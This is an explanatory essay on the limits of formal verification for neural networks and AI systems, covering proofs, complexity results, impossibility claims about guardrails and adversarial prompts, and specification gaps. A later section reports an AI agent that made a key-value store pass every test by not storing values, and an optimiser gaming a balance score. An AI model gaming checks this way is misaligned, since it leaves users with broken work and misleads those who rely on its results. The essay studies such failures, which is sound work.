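# Whether formal verification can guarantee the safety of learned systems too complex to verify whole

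## What a formal proof guarantees and why learned systems resist it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers use it where failure is expensive or dangerous. The best-known verified software includes CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system. People wrote that software line by line and knew why each line was there. Much newer software contains learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. These components help drive cars, read medical images and write text. Nobody has yet proved a broad safety property of a large learned component as a whole. Researchers have instead proved properties of parts of these systems, of their behaviour on small sets of inputs, or of simpler mechanisms placed around them, and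 they disagree about how much these proofs guarantee.

### A small program and its proof

Verification needs a model of the system, a specification (the precise statement of the property at issue) and a proof that connects them. A short sorting program is enough to see all three. The computer scientist W. D. Maurer discussed it in a letter of November 1979, printed among the *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The program puts a list of 100 numbers, A(1) to A(100), into ascending order:

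1. Start with i = 1.
2. Compare A(i) with its neighbour A(i+1).
3. If the two are in order, raise i by 1.
4. If they are out of order, swap them and lower i by 1, or raise it to 2 if i was 1.
5. Stop if i has reached 100. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The model is the program's text together with the rules of the programming language, under which every comparison is correct and a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. The specification is that, given any list of 100 numbers, the program stops and leaves the same numbers in ascending order.

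The program only swaps numbers, so the list always contains the same ones. Whenever the program reaches step 2, the first i numbers are already in order. This is trivially true when i = 1, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so the whole list is in order when i reaches 100.

It is less obvious that the program ever stops, because i wanders up and down. Maurer recalled that a colleague, an expert in verification, was stuck on exactly this, and that the answer came to him on the motorway after he had left the colleague's office. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and consider the quantity 2U − i + 99. It is a whole number, and it is never negative at step 2. It also shrinks on every trip round the loop:

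| What happens | Change in U | Change in i | Change in 2U − i + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap when i = 1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap when i > 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A whole number that cannot go below zero can decrease only a finite number of times. Since 100 numbers form 4,950 pairs, the quantity starts at 9,998 at most, so the program can return to step 2 at most 9,998 times.

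Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* describes a general method for proving programs correct. A verifier attaches assertions to points in a program and follows every path from one assertion to the next, which reduces the program's correctness to a list of formulas to prove. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each proved a small program correct this way long before Robert Floyd generalized the method in 1967.

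Each test tries only one ordering of the input, and a hundred different numbers can be arranged in about 9 × 10^157 orders. The proof covers all of them in three cases. A tester also can't safely assume that untested cases resemble the tested ones. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The database program SQLite has millions of tests, as Keles points out in a blog post, but researchers still find bugs in it.

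But the proof covers only the cases in the model. A faulty memory chip could corrupt the sorted list even though every line of the proof is correct. This is an example of the model gap, the difference between the system as modelled and the real system. There can also be a specification gap, a difference between the property someone wrote down and the behaviour people want. If the users wanted the largest number first, the program would meet its specification but sort the list in the wrong order for them.

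### Neural networks, and what a method can prove about them

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a number z. In many networks, the unit then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and constants, together called parameters, in many small steps until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones.

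A toy network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One ReLU computes max(0, x − y), another computes max(0, y − x), and the output is their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. The proof has two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the same argument applies with x and y swapped.

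Working out the range of each unit separately takes less computation. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This calculation replaces the network with an overapproximation, a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do and usually more. Here it also allows both units to reach 1 at once, which never happens in the real network. The bound of 2 is therefore correct but too loose to prove the specification.

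A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when it is false of the model, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true of the model. Working by cases is both sound and complete for the toy network, while the range calculation is sound but incomplete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that always answered "not proved" would be sound and one that always answered "proved" would be complete. No method can be both sound and complete for every property of programs in general, a known result in the theory of computation, but such methods do exist for a fixed network of ReLUs.

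Verifying a neural network exactly can take too much computation. Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many patterns cannot occur, and good solvers discard large groups of them at once, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off between exactness and scalability. Complete methods turn the network and the negation of the specification into constraints and search for an input that satisfies both; if none exists, the property holds. These methods give exact answers but scale badly. Incomplete methods based on overapproximation scale better but produce false alarms.

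### Where the usual route breaks down

A neural network is precise enough for formal proof. Every weight is recorded and the arithmetic is elementary, so an exact model of the network is the easiest ingredient of a proof to obtain. The network lacks an insight like the one used in the sorting proof, that the first i numbers are always in order. The designer of the sorting program had some such idea in mind, but nobody chose the weights of a trained network for a reason. There is no written design from which a verifier could take the assertions that would break a long proof into short steps.

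Without those steps, a verifier has to reason about all the parameters together. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the benchmark networks in the field's regular competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions. Even at the smaller scale, an analysis can take from seconds to days. Most research also concerns simple architectures, and few publications cover the transformer networks behind language models.

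Learned systems are also hard to specify. One sentence was enough for sorting, but an equivalent specification for a network that must recognise pedestrians would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and no one knows how to write that definition. Developers use labelled pictures instead, but the labels give the right answer only for those pictures. Dolcetti and colleagues find the problem worse for systems that generate text or images, because there is no single correct label to compare an output with, and it is hard even to decide which properties are worth proving.

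Proving safety also requires a model of the system's surroundings. The sorting program only ever receives a list of 100 numbers, but a self-driving car meets weather, roadworks and other drivers. If the model allows other vehicles to move in every physically possible way, one of them can always hit the car, so no proof of safety exists. If the model restricts their movements, the proof applies only while real drivers stay within those restrictions.

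### The disputes of 1979 and 1988

Doubts about such proofs long predate neural networks. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a written proof settles little by itself, citing Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, which stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In their account, mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as colleagues read its proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, but program verifications are too long and dull to receive this scrutiny. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line package to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines that nobody will read. They also objected that the step from what people want to a formal specification is informal, so no formal proof can cover it. They saw no reason to believe that a big verification could be the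 sum of many small ones.

The replies were sharp. Edsger Dijkstra, who had seen an earlier conference version, complained in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* that the paper painted proofs of programs as ugly and then concluded that nobody would discuss them. Leslie Lamport, in another of the 1979 letters, compared a program without a demonstration of its correctness to a mathematical conjecture. Maurer answered point by point. He observed that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either; programmers trust the compiler. He accepted that nobody can prove what users want, and expected verified programs to contain bugs for that reason, such as a cheque for $0.00 that nobody had thought to forbid. But he maintained that proofs of a program's parts can be combined. If a program consists of a main part and n subroutines, each with a stated condition for its input and its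 output, then verifying it ordinarily takes only n + 1 small verifications.

De Millo and his co-authors replied that Maurer could mull over his sorting program because it was compact and interesting, but they doubted he would do the same for an accounting package. They also saw no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing.

Later experience has contradicted them on readability. The seL4 kernel is a real system with a machine-checked proof, and Paulson writes that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code; those that researchers found in CompCert were in its unverified parts. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, reports that companies now sell automatically generated correctness proofs that no one can understand, and sees this as no great drawback for a buyer who trusts the proof system. The objection about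 the informal step, however, is as strong as before. Maurer's answer about subroutines also works only if someone can write down what each subroutine requires and delivers. The layers of a trained network come with no such conditions, so the old doubt about adding up small proofs returns for learned systems.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm with certainty because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical chain of causes. A completely reliable method of guaranteeing the program's performance was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences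 of running it in a given environment.

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous, and denied that anyone in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had promised one in substance, though not in those words. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and thought both camps were prone to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about a computer are theorems about a model of it, and they apply to the machine to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and for computer hardware the fit is unusually good. Barwise was far more worried about users and surroundings, which he considered much harder to model than the solar system.

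Fetzer's strict point is correct, but it applies equally to bridges and satellites, so it gives no special reason to reject proofs about programs. Paulson thinks it is an objection only to giving up testing altogether, which the developers of seL4 have not done. They still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether its interface is what they intended. Systems differ in how reliably they match their models. A logic gate almost always behaves like its model, whereas a model of city traffic, or of the people who talk to a chatbot, may be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of.

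People now disagree about whether partial proofs add up to a guarantee, and about whether it is possible to bound the behaviour of a system without understanding it. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to an explicit mathematical model of the world, believe that useful guarantees are attainable. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. The sorting proof depended on understanding why the program works. An exhaustive search through cases does not require that understanding, and neither does a simple verified mechanism that blocks dangerous actions regardless of what produced them. How far such methods can go with a network that nobody can explain is still disputed.

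## Choosing a claim that theory does not rule out

Before proving a system safe, someone has to choose the statement to prove. Mathematicians showed decades ago that some statements cannot be proved, but people often cite those results against claims to which they do not apply.

### Forms of guarantee

The simplest kind of guarantee is that every input in a set X produces an output with a property P. The bound on the toy network had this form, with X the set of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. Proving such a guarantee requires an exact description of X, a model that includes everything the system can do, and an argument that covers every member of X.

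X must also contain every combination of circumstances that can occur together. *CAGE* (2026), which is about authorising the actions of AI agents that use software tools, proves that two certificates can both be correct while the claim people need is false. Suppose an agent may pay bills of up to $100 for verified customers and up to $70 for unverified ones, and its records show a verified customer with a bill of $60. One certificate allows for an error of up to $20 in the amount, and the payment is safe because $80 is below $100. The other allows for an error in the customer's status, and the payment is safe because $60 is below $70. If both errors occur, the agent could pay $80 for an unverified customer, which is over the $70 limit.

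A conditional guarantee states that if certain assumptions hold, the property holds. The claim about every input in X is a simple case, since it assumes that the input belongs to X. Adding assumptions can make a conditional claim easier to prove but less useful. For example, "If no other vehicle moves, this car never hits a moving vehicle" is true of every car, but it is no help on a road where other vehicles move. A useful conditional guarantee therefore needs assumptions that someone can check and a plan for when they fail.

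A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on the chance of failure, with a stated confidence. A maker might claim at most one failure in 10,000 trips with 95% confidence, meaning that the method used to calculate the bound gives a false one at most 5% of the time. The claim requires a defined population of trips and a random sample from it. The bound does not cover attacks, because an attacker searches for the worst input instead of picking one at random.

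### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem of 1953 is the result people cite most often against verification. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word FIRE. For any program Q and input w, we could write a new program that runs Q on w silently and then prints FIRE. The new program prints FIRE exactly when Q stops on w, so the supposed procedure would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

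So every procedure fails on some program, but this does not mean that one program defeats every procedure, let alone that a particular program of interest does. Maurer's sorting program, for example, provably stops, regardless of what Rice's theorem implies about programs in general. A procedure can also avoid error by answering "don't know" in hard cases, which makes it sound but incomplete.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. This is correct if it means that no single verifier can do so for all systems, but it goes too far as a claim about each individual system.

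Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 does apply to individual programs. For any fixed, consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some programs run forever but the axioms cannot prove that they do. One example is a program that searches the consequences of the axioms for a contradiction. A neural network with finitely many possible inputs cannot be such a program, because running it on every input would settle the question.

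### Finite problems that are still too large

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can take 256 grey levels, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A fixed network processes each image in a finite number of steps, so any property of its outputs is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine in finite time whether the property holds. But the obvious procedure, checking every image, is impossible to carry out. If there were one computer for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and each had checked 10^20 images a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^118 images.

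A cleverer method reasons about many inputs at once, and complexity theory studies how hard this is. The problem is to decide whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given range, where linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the range. A verifier uses the unsafe outputs as the range, so an answer of "no" means that no permitted input produces an unsafe output. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

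A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

For a ReLU network, the short evidence that an unsafe input exists is a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing that list leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input as evidence, but did not show that its numbers are short enough to write down. The repaired argument also shows that verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

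Sälzer and Lange, following Katz and colleagues, show that the problem is hard by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

1. Each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C.
2. A clause with terms a, b and c becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if none is.
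3. The output is the sum of the clauses. With three clauses, it can reach 3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
4. Inputs are real numbers, so something must exclude values such as 0.5. For each input x, the network also computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The specification requires all these values to be 0.

The corresponding part of the 2017 proof allowed other values. The repaired proof shows that a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could be used to solve every 3SAT problem quickly. Verification remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and one output.

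Under this result, an unsafe input is easy to confirm once found, but proving safety means showing that none exists, and that proof may have to be enormous. The result describes only the worst case, however, and practical algorithms do verify many networks of moderate size.

### Networks that read text

A network that reads text can take inputs of any length, so there may be no finite list of cases to check. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a procedure can always tell if a transformer encoder, a network that reads a whole text and then accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one text. Most verification tasks include this problem. For instance, verifying that an encoder accepts only texts in a required format means showing that it accepts no text that breaks the format. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell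 and Lin (2025) asked the same question about a simplified transformer in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position at a time.

| Network | Conditions | Is the question decidable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | Any length, exact numbers | No | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | Any length, precision grows with the logarithm of the length | No | Sälzer and colleagues |
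| Transformer encoder | At most n symbols | Yes, but NP-complete or harder, depending on how n is written | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | Any length, fixed precision | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Simplified transformer | Any length | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time needed to check it may grow exponentially. EXPSPACE-complete problems can require memory that grows exponentially. The simplified transformer is this hard to check because a small one can implement a huge counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family of transformers, numbered by n, whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot contain such counters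 and may therefore be easier to verify.

Precision matters just as much for recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and store their memory in a list of numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a network with D such numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. A computer could in principle explore them all, although 1,000 numbers of 16 bits already allow 2^16,000 states. With unlimited precision, verification is undecidable, a result included in Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves undecidability for a related architecture even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

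A deployed language model uses numbers of fixed width and reads a limited amount of text at a time, so questions about its response to a single input are decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer them. An agent that can save and reread files without limit comes closer to the undecidable case. Even there, as Sälzer and colleagues point out, the theorems rule out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete at once, so a verifier that sometimes returns no answer is still possible.

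### The impossibility claims of 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers claim limits that apply directly to AI safety. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

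The proof constructs a program G that a given AI system A cannot classify correctly. G runs A on G's own text. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system cannot answer "always stops", because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So G does stop, and anyone who trusts A to be safe can prove this, but A can never give that answer. This version assumes that A always finishes, and the full proof removes the assumption.

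The problem remains with a time limit or a looser standard of truth. For any limit T, there is a program that provably fails to stop within T steps, but a safe A must answer "don't know" on it unless A itself runs for almost T steps. Now suppose A always finishes and only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

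The mathematics is correct, but "safe" here means truthful. The theorem shows that a sound verifier is incomplete and that the people who trust it can identify a problem it misses. It does not rule out proving that a system never exceeds a speed limit or never releases a password. The standard for general intelligence is also strict, since a single missed problem disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may be adequate in practice.

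NIST, the US standards agency, announced a broader-sounding result in June 2026. According to its scientist Apostol Vassilev, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input that tricks an AI system into breaking its rules). His proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

Vassilev considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. For any n, this is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some x, however large n was. A short program could then search all prompts and proofs for such an x and output it. The only part of the program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement.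 Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974.

The checker therefore cannot verify how long a program must be to produce x. That is separate from whether x is harmful, and the proof does not show that any guardrail would let x through. Vassilev defines the set from which x comes as the prompts that the policy blocks. A simple counterexample also refutes the broad conclusion. A guardrail that accepts only a thousand approved questions and blocks everything else is finite, and no adversarial prompt gets past it if the approved questions are harmless. Such a system would be much less useful than a chatbot, but the theorem does not require the system to be useful. Vassilev's version for limited input lengths is weaker still, because it counts the case in which the unverifiable statement is false as a success.

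Vassilev's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when they fail. The record of successful attacks supports this better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks failed, but persistent attackers got nearly every AI agent to break its rules. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) offers a more relevant theoretical argument because it concerns the detection of harm itself. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters without access to a model's internals face severe computational barriers to detecting harmful prompts and outputs. It leaves open what a verifier with full access to the model could do.

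Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and repeats the mistake. Hasan proves that, for large n, no fixed sound verifier can prove "this decision obeys the policy and has complexity above n". Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces a full record of the decision. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all complex decisions that obey the policy. But only the claim about complexity causes the difficulty. If the policy is that a car's chosen speed must stay below 30 km/h, a verifier only has to read the speed, however complicated the camera image recorded with it. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision. This is a reasonable design, but it would not avoid the limit if the limit were real, because some fixed checker must still accept those proofs.

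### Building only what comes with a proof

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and engineers can choose which programs to build. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe AI, tells critics who cite Turing's halting problem that nobody has to verify software in general if designers write theirs so that its safety is provable. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but point out that engineers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned. They also propose requiring every system to halt after finitely many steps.

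Under such a policy, people run a system only if it comes with a proof. The checker only confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, which it can always do in finite time. It rejects unsafe systems and also safe ones that lack a proof, so it never has to solve the problem that Rice showed to be unsolvable. The reply is logically correct, but how practical the policy is depends on how many useful systems it excludes.

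Some software can be written in a restricted language with little loss. If a programming language allows only loops with a limit set in advance, every program in it stops, and the language is still adequate for a payroll or a simple brake controller. Some programs cannot be written in it, including an interpreter for the language itself, but few users would miss them.

The drawback is greatest for the tasks that people give to neural networks. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network. A policy that demanded a proof of correct recognition would therefore exclude almost every image recogniser. A builder could instead prove a weaker property, such as that small changes to a picture do not change the answer. That may be worth having, but it does not show that the answers are correct, because a network that calls every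 picture a cat also satisfies it.

Omohundro suggests another way to keep the abilities of an unproved AI system. The system produces programs or designs together with proofs, and people use only those that a trusted checker accepts. This works well for a sorting routine, because people can state exactly what it should do. It helps much less with medical advice, for which nobody has such a statement. Even for code, the proof may not cover effects on other systems. A program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, but proving that its messages will never crash another company's server would require an accurate model of that server.

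## Turning the wanted behaviour into a property that can be proved

Once people have chosen a claim, they have to write it down exactly. The verifier checks the system only against the written version, so a mistake in that version carries over into the guarantee even if every step of the proof is correct.

### Specifications that a faulty system can meet

Suppose the specification of a sorting program is "any list the program returns is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no numbers out of order, and a verifier would correctly report the property as proved. The obvious repair is to add "and has the same elements as the input". Even that needs care, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

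| Specification | Faulty program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any list returned is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list | Empty list |
| Also, every number in one list appears in the other | Sorts but drops repeats | 1, 3 |
| Also, each number appears equally often in both | Runs forever | None |
| Also, the program always stops | Sorts correctly but takes a century | 1, 3, 3 |

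Experts miss such mistakes too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check found the error. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" fixed it by also requiring the result to include every element that is in both lists.

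"Never collide" has the same fault. A car that never moves can't drive into anything, so it meets the specification. A machine that does nothing will satisfy any specification that only forbids things, unless standing still is one of them. The designer therefore has to add something the car must achieve. Engineers call the combined task a reach-avoid problem, in which the car must reach one set of states, such as being parked at its destination, without ever entering another, such as touching a cyclist.

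If a fallen tree blocks the only road, no car can meet the added requirement to arrive, so the specification needs an exception for blocked roads. But if any stationary vehicle ahead counts as a blockage, the car may wait behind a parked van all day. Standing still can also be dangerous, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway.

A specification can also be too strict. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate both kinds of error with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is missing. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, with positions counted from 0, the first 20 is at position 1. They give four faulty specifications:

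1. The input condition requires each number to be larger than the one before, which excludes this list.
2. The input condition checks only the length of the list, which lets in unsorted lists.
3. The output condition does not allow −1, so it rejects the right answer when the number is missing.
4. The output condition accepts position 3, which holds a 20 but not the first one.

The second and third errors are usually found, because they make a correct program fail verification and someone looks for the reason. The first and fourth are more dangerous. The first lets the proof succeed without covering lists with repeats, and the fourth can let a wrong program pass.

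### Three gaps, of which proof closes one

Researchers asked an AI agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test. It achieved this by not storing the values. The benchmark generated them by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the rule's starting number and recalculated each value when it was requested.

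*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses this case to distinguish three ways in which an accepted program can fail. The requirement gap is the same as the specification gap. In this case, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever its clients send. There was also a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable but those of real clients are not. The evaluation gap is the difference between the written requirements and what the checking procedure accepts. It arises when a program breaks a written requirement in a case that the model allows but no test tries.

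If the proof system is correct, a proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case in the model. It can't close the other two gaps because its premises, the written requirements and the model, don't refer to what the customers had in mind or what real clients will send. Even if a verifier had proved that the fast store returns the right value for every request in the benchmark, the store would still lose its customers' data.

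The two outer gaps also need separate repairs. A benchmark with unpredictable values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still be missing from the specification. Another of their cases had no model gap. An optimiser had to balance the load in a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that sends each input to a few of its many specialised parts. The objective did not require every part to receive inputs, so the optimiser improved the balance score by sending nothing to some parts.

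Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing setting, nobody can certify that a specification is finished. People can often judge a particular behaviour without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. They also discover what they want by watching the system. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent pays out the first one over $1,000. And nobody can consider every possible situation in advance. A program trained to predict people's judgements would not solve this, since it could match every recorded judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

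They accept that both outer gaps can be closed when the task is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum, starting again from 0 after 255. There are only 65,536 possible input pairs, and one line of arithmetic defines the right answer for each. A guarantee that the sums are correct does not cover the adder's speed, power consumption or behaviour in the heat, each of which would need its own requirements and model.

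The argument is convincing, but it shows only that the specification gap may remain, not that it is large. The gap's size depends heavily on the property.

### Which properties people can state

Limits on actions and physical quantities are the easiest to write. "The pump never delivers more than 10 units of insulin in an hour" refers only to the pump's commands. "The patient's blood glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre" is just as exact, but proving it requires a model of the patient's body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the proposal, makes the same distinction between specifications about a system's outputs and specifications about their outcomes. Only specifications about outputs can do without a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. They also protect less, because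 10 units may be too much for a patient who hasn't eaten. The goal is that the patient comes to no harm, but that is not yet a mathematical statement.

Perception is harder to specify. There is no formal definition of a pedestrian, for example, and a hand-written detector would need one just as a neural network does, so the difficulty lies in the task. Software can try to infer a general rule from labelled photographs, but that rule is a guess from limited data, and someone has to check it.

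One way round the problem is to specify what the whole car must do and derive the detector's requirements from that. Suppose the car must never drive into a stationary object in its lane. At 50 km/h it covers about 7 metres in the half second before the brakes act. If it then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 12 metres to stop. The detector must therefore report anything in the lane within about 19 metres. It no longer has to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, and it may ignore everything farther away.

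This requirement is much more modest, and it is precise about distances. But it concerns objects on the road, and the network receives pixels. To prove it, a verifier would need a model of how every possible object, in every light and weather, turns into an image. Working backwards therefore moves part of the difficulty from the specification to the model.

Honesty, manipulation and harm are the hardest properties to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to require that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. They note that this needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist, they say, but neither concept is easy to formalise in general. One common approach compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Under that definition, doing nothing is always harmless, so a medical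 system that never treats anyone would meet the requirement. Comparing the outcome with that of good treatment instead would need a definition of good treatment.

People can state narrow versions of honesty exactly. For example, a verifier could check that every quotation in a report appears word for word in the document it cites. But a report can pass that check and still mislead readers by leaving out the sentence that follows each quotation. Manipulation also depends on the listener, because a warning that informs one person may frighten another into a bad decision.

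Young (2025) uses information theory in *What is Harm?* to argue that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system if the standard of harm lies outside the system's specification. The argument is only against completeness, so a designer could still write a specification that forbids all harmful actions along with many harmless ones. A machine that can only switch a lamp on and off might meet such a specification and remain useful, but a system that gives advice could lose most of its value.

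Supporters of guaranteed safe AI concede much of this. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, since natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable, and recommends it for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. One critic who commented on the post called the claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another asked how anyone would formally specify that an AI system will not exploit human psychology. The post lists the ability to exploit human psychology among the dangers the approach is meant to address, by keeping people from dealing directly with a system that has it.

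### Most software never had a specification

Conventional software poses the same difficulty. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds (2025) draws on his experience at Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thinks this would be possible, perhaps for less than $2.4 billion, because researchers have already verified a compiler and know what a compiler should do. He thinks humanity would fail if the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

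Dodds thinks the most useful specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe a clear boundary between the system and everything else, the people involved agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels have specifications like this, and they are also the field's success stories. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Most other systems have many informal specifications, such as manuals, slides, tests and the behaviour of the existing program, but he sees reason to believe that nobody could write a precise and coherent one.

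This strong claim applies to a specification of the whole system. Dodds himself points out that the programming language Rust guarantees a simple property, freedom from memory errors, for any program in its safe subset, whatever the program is for. A browser written in that subset would have a useful guarantee even though nobody could define a browser. Similarly, a proof that a learned system never moves a robot arm faster than a set speed does not require a definition of good housework.

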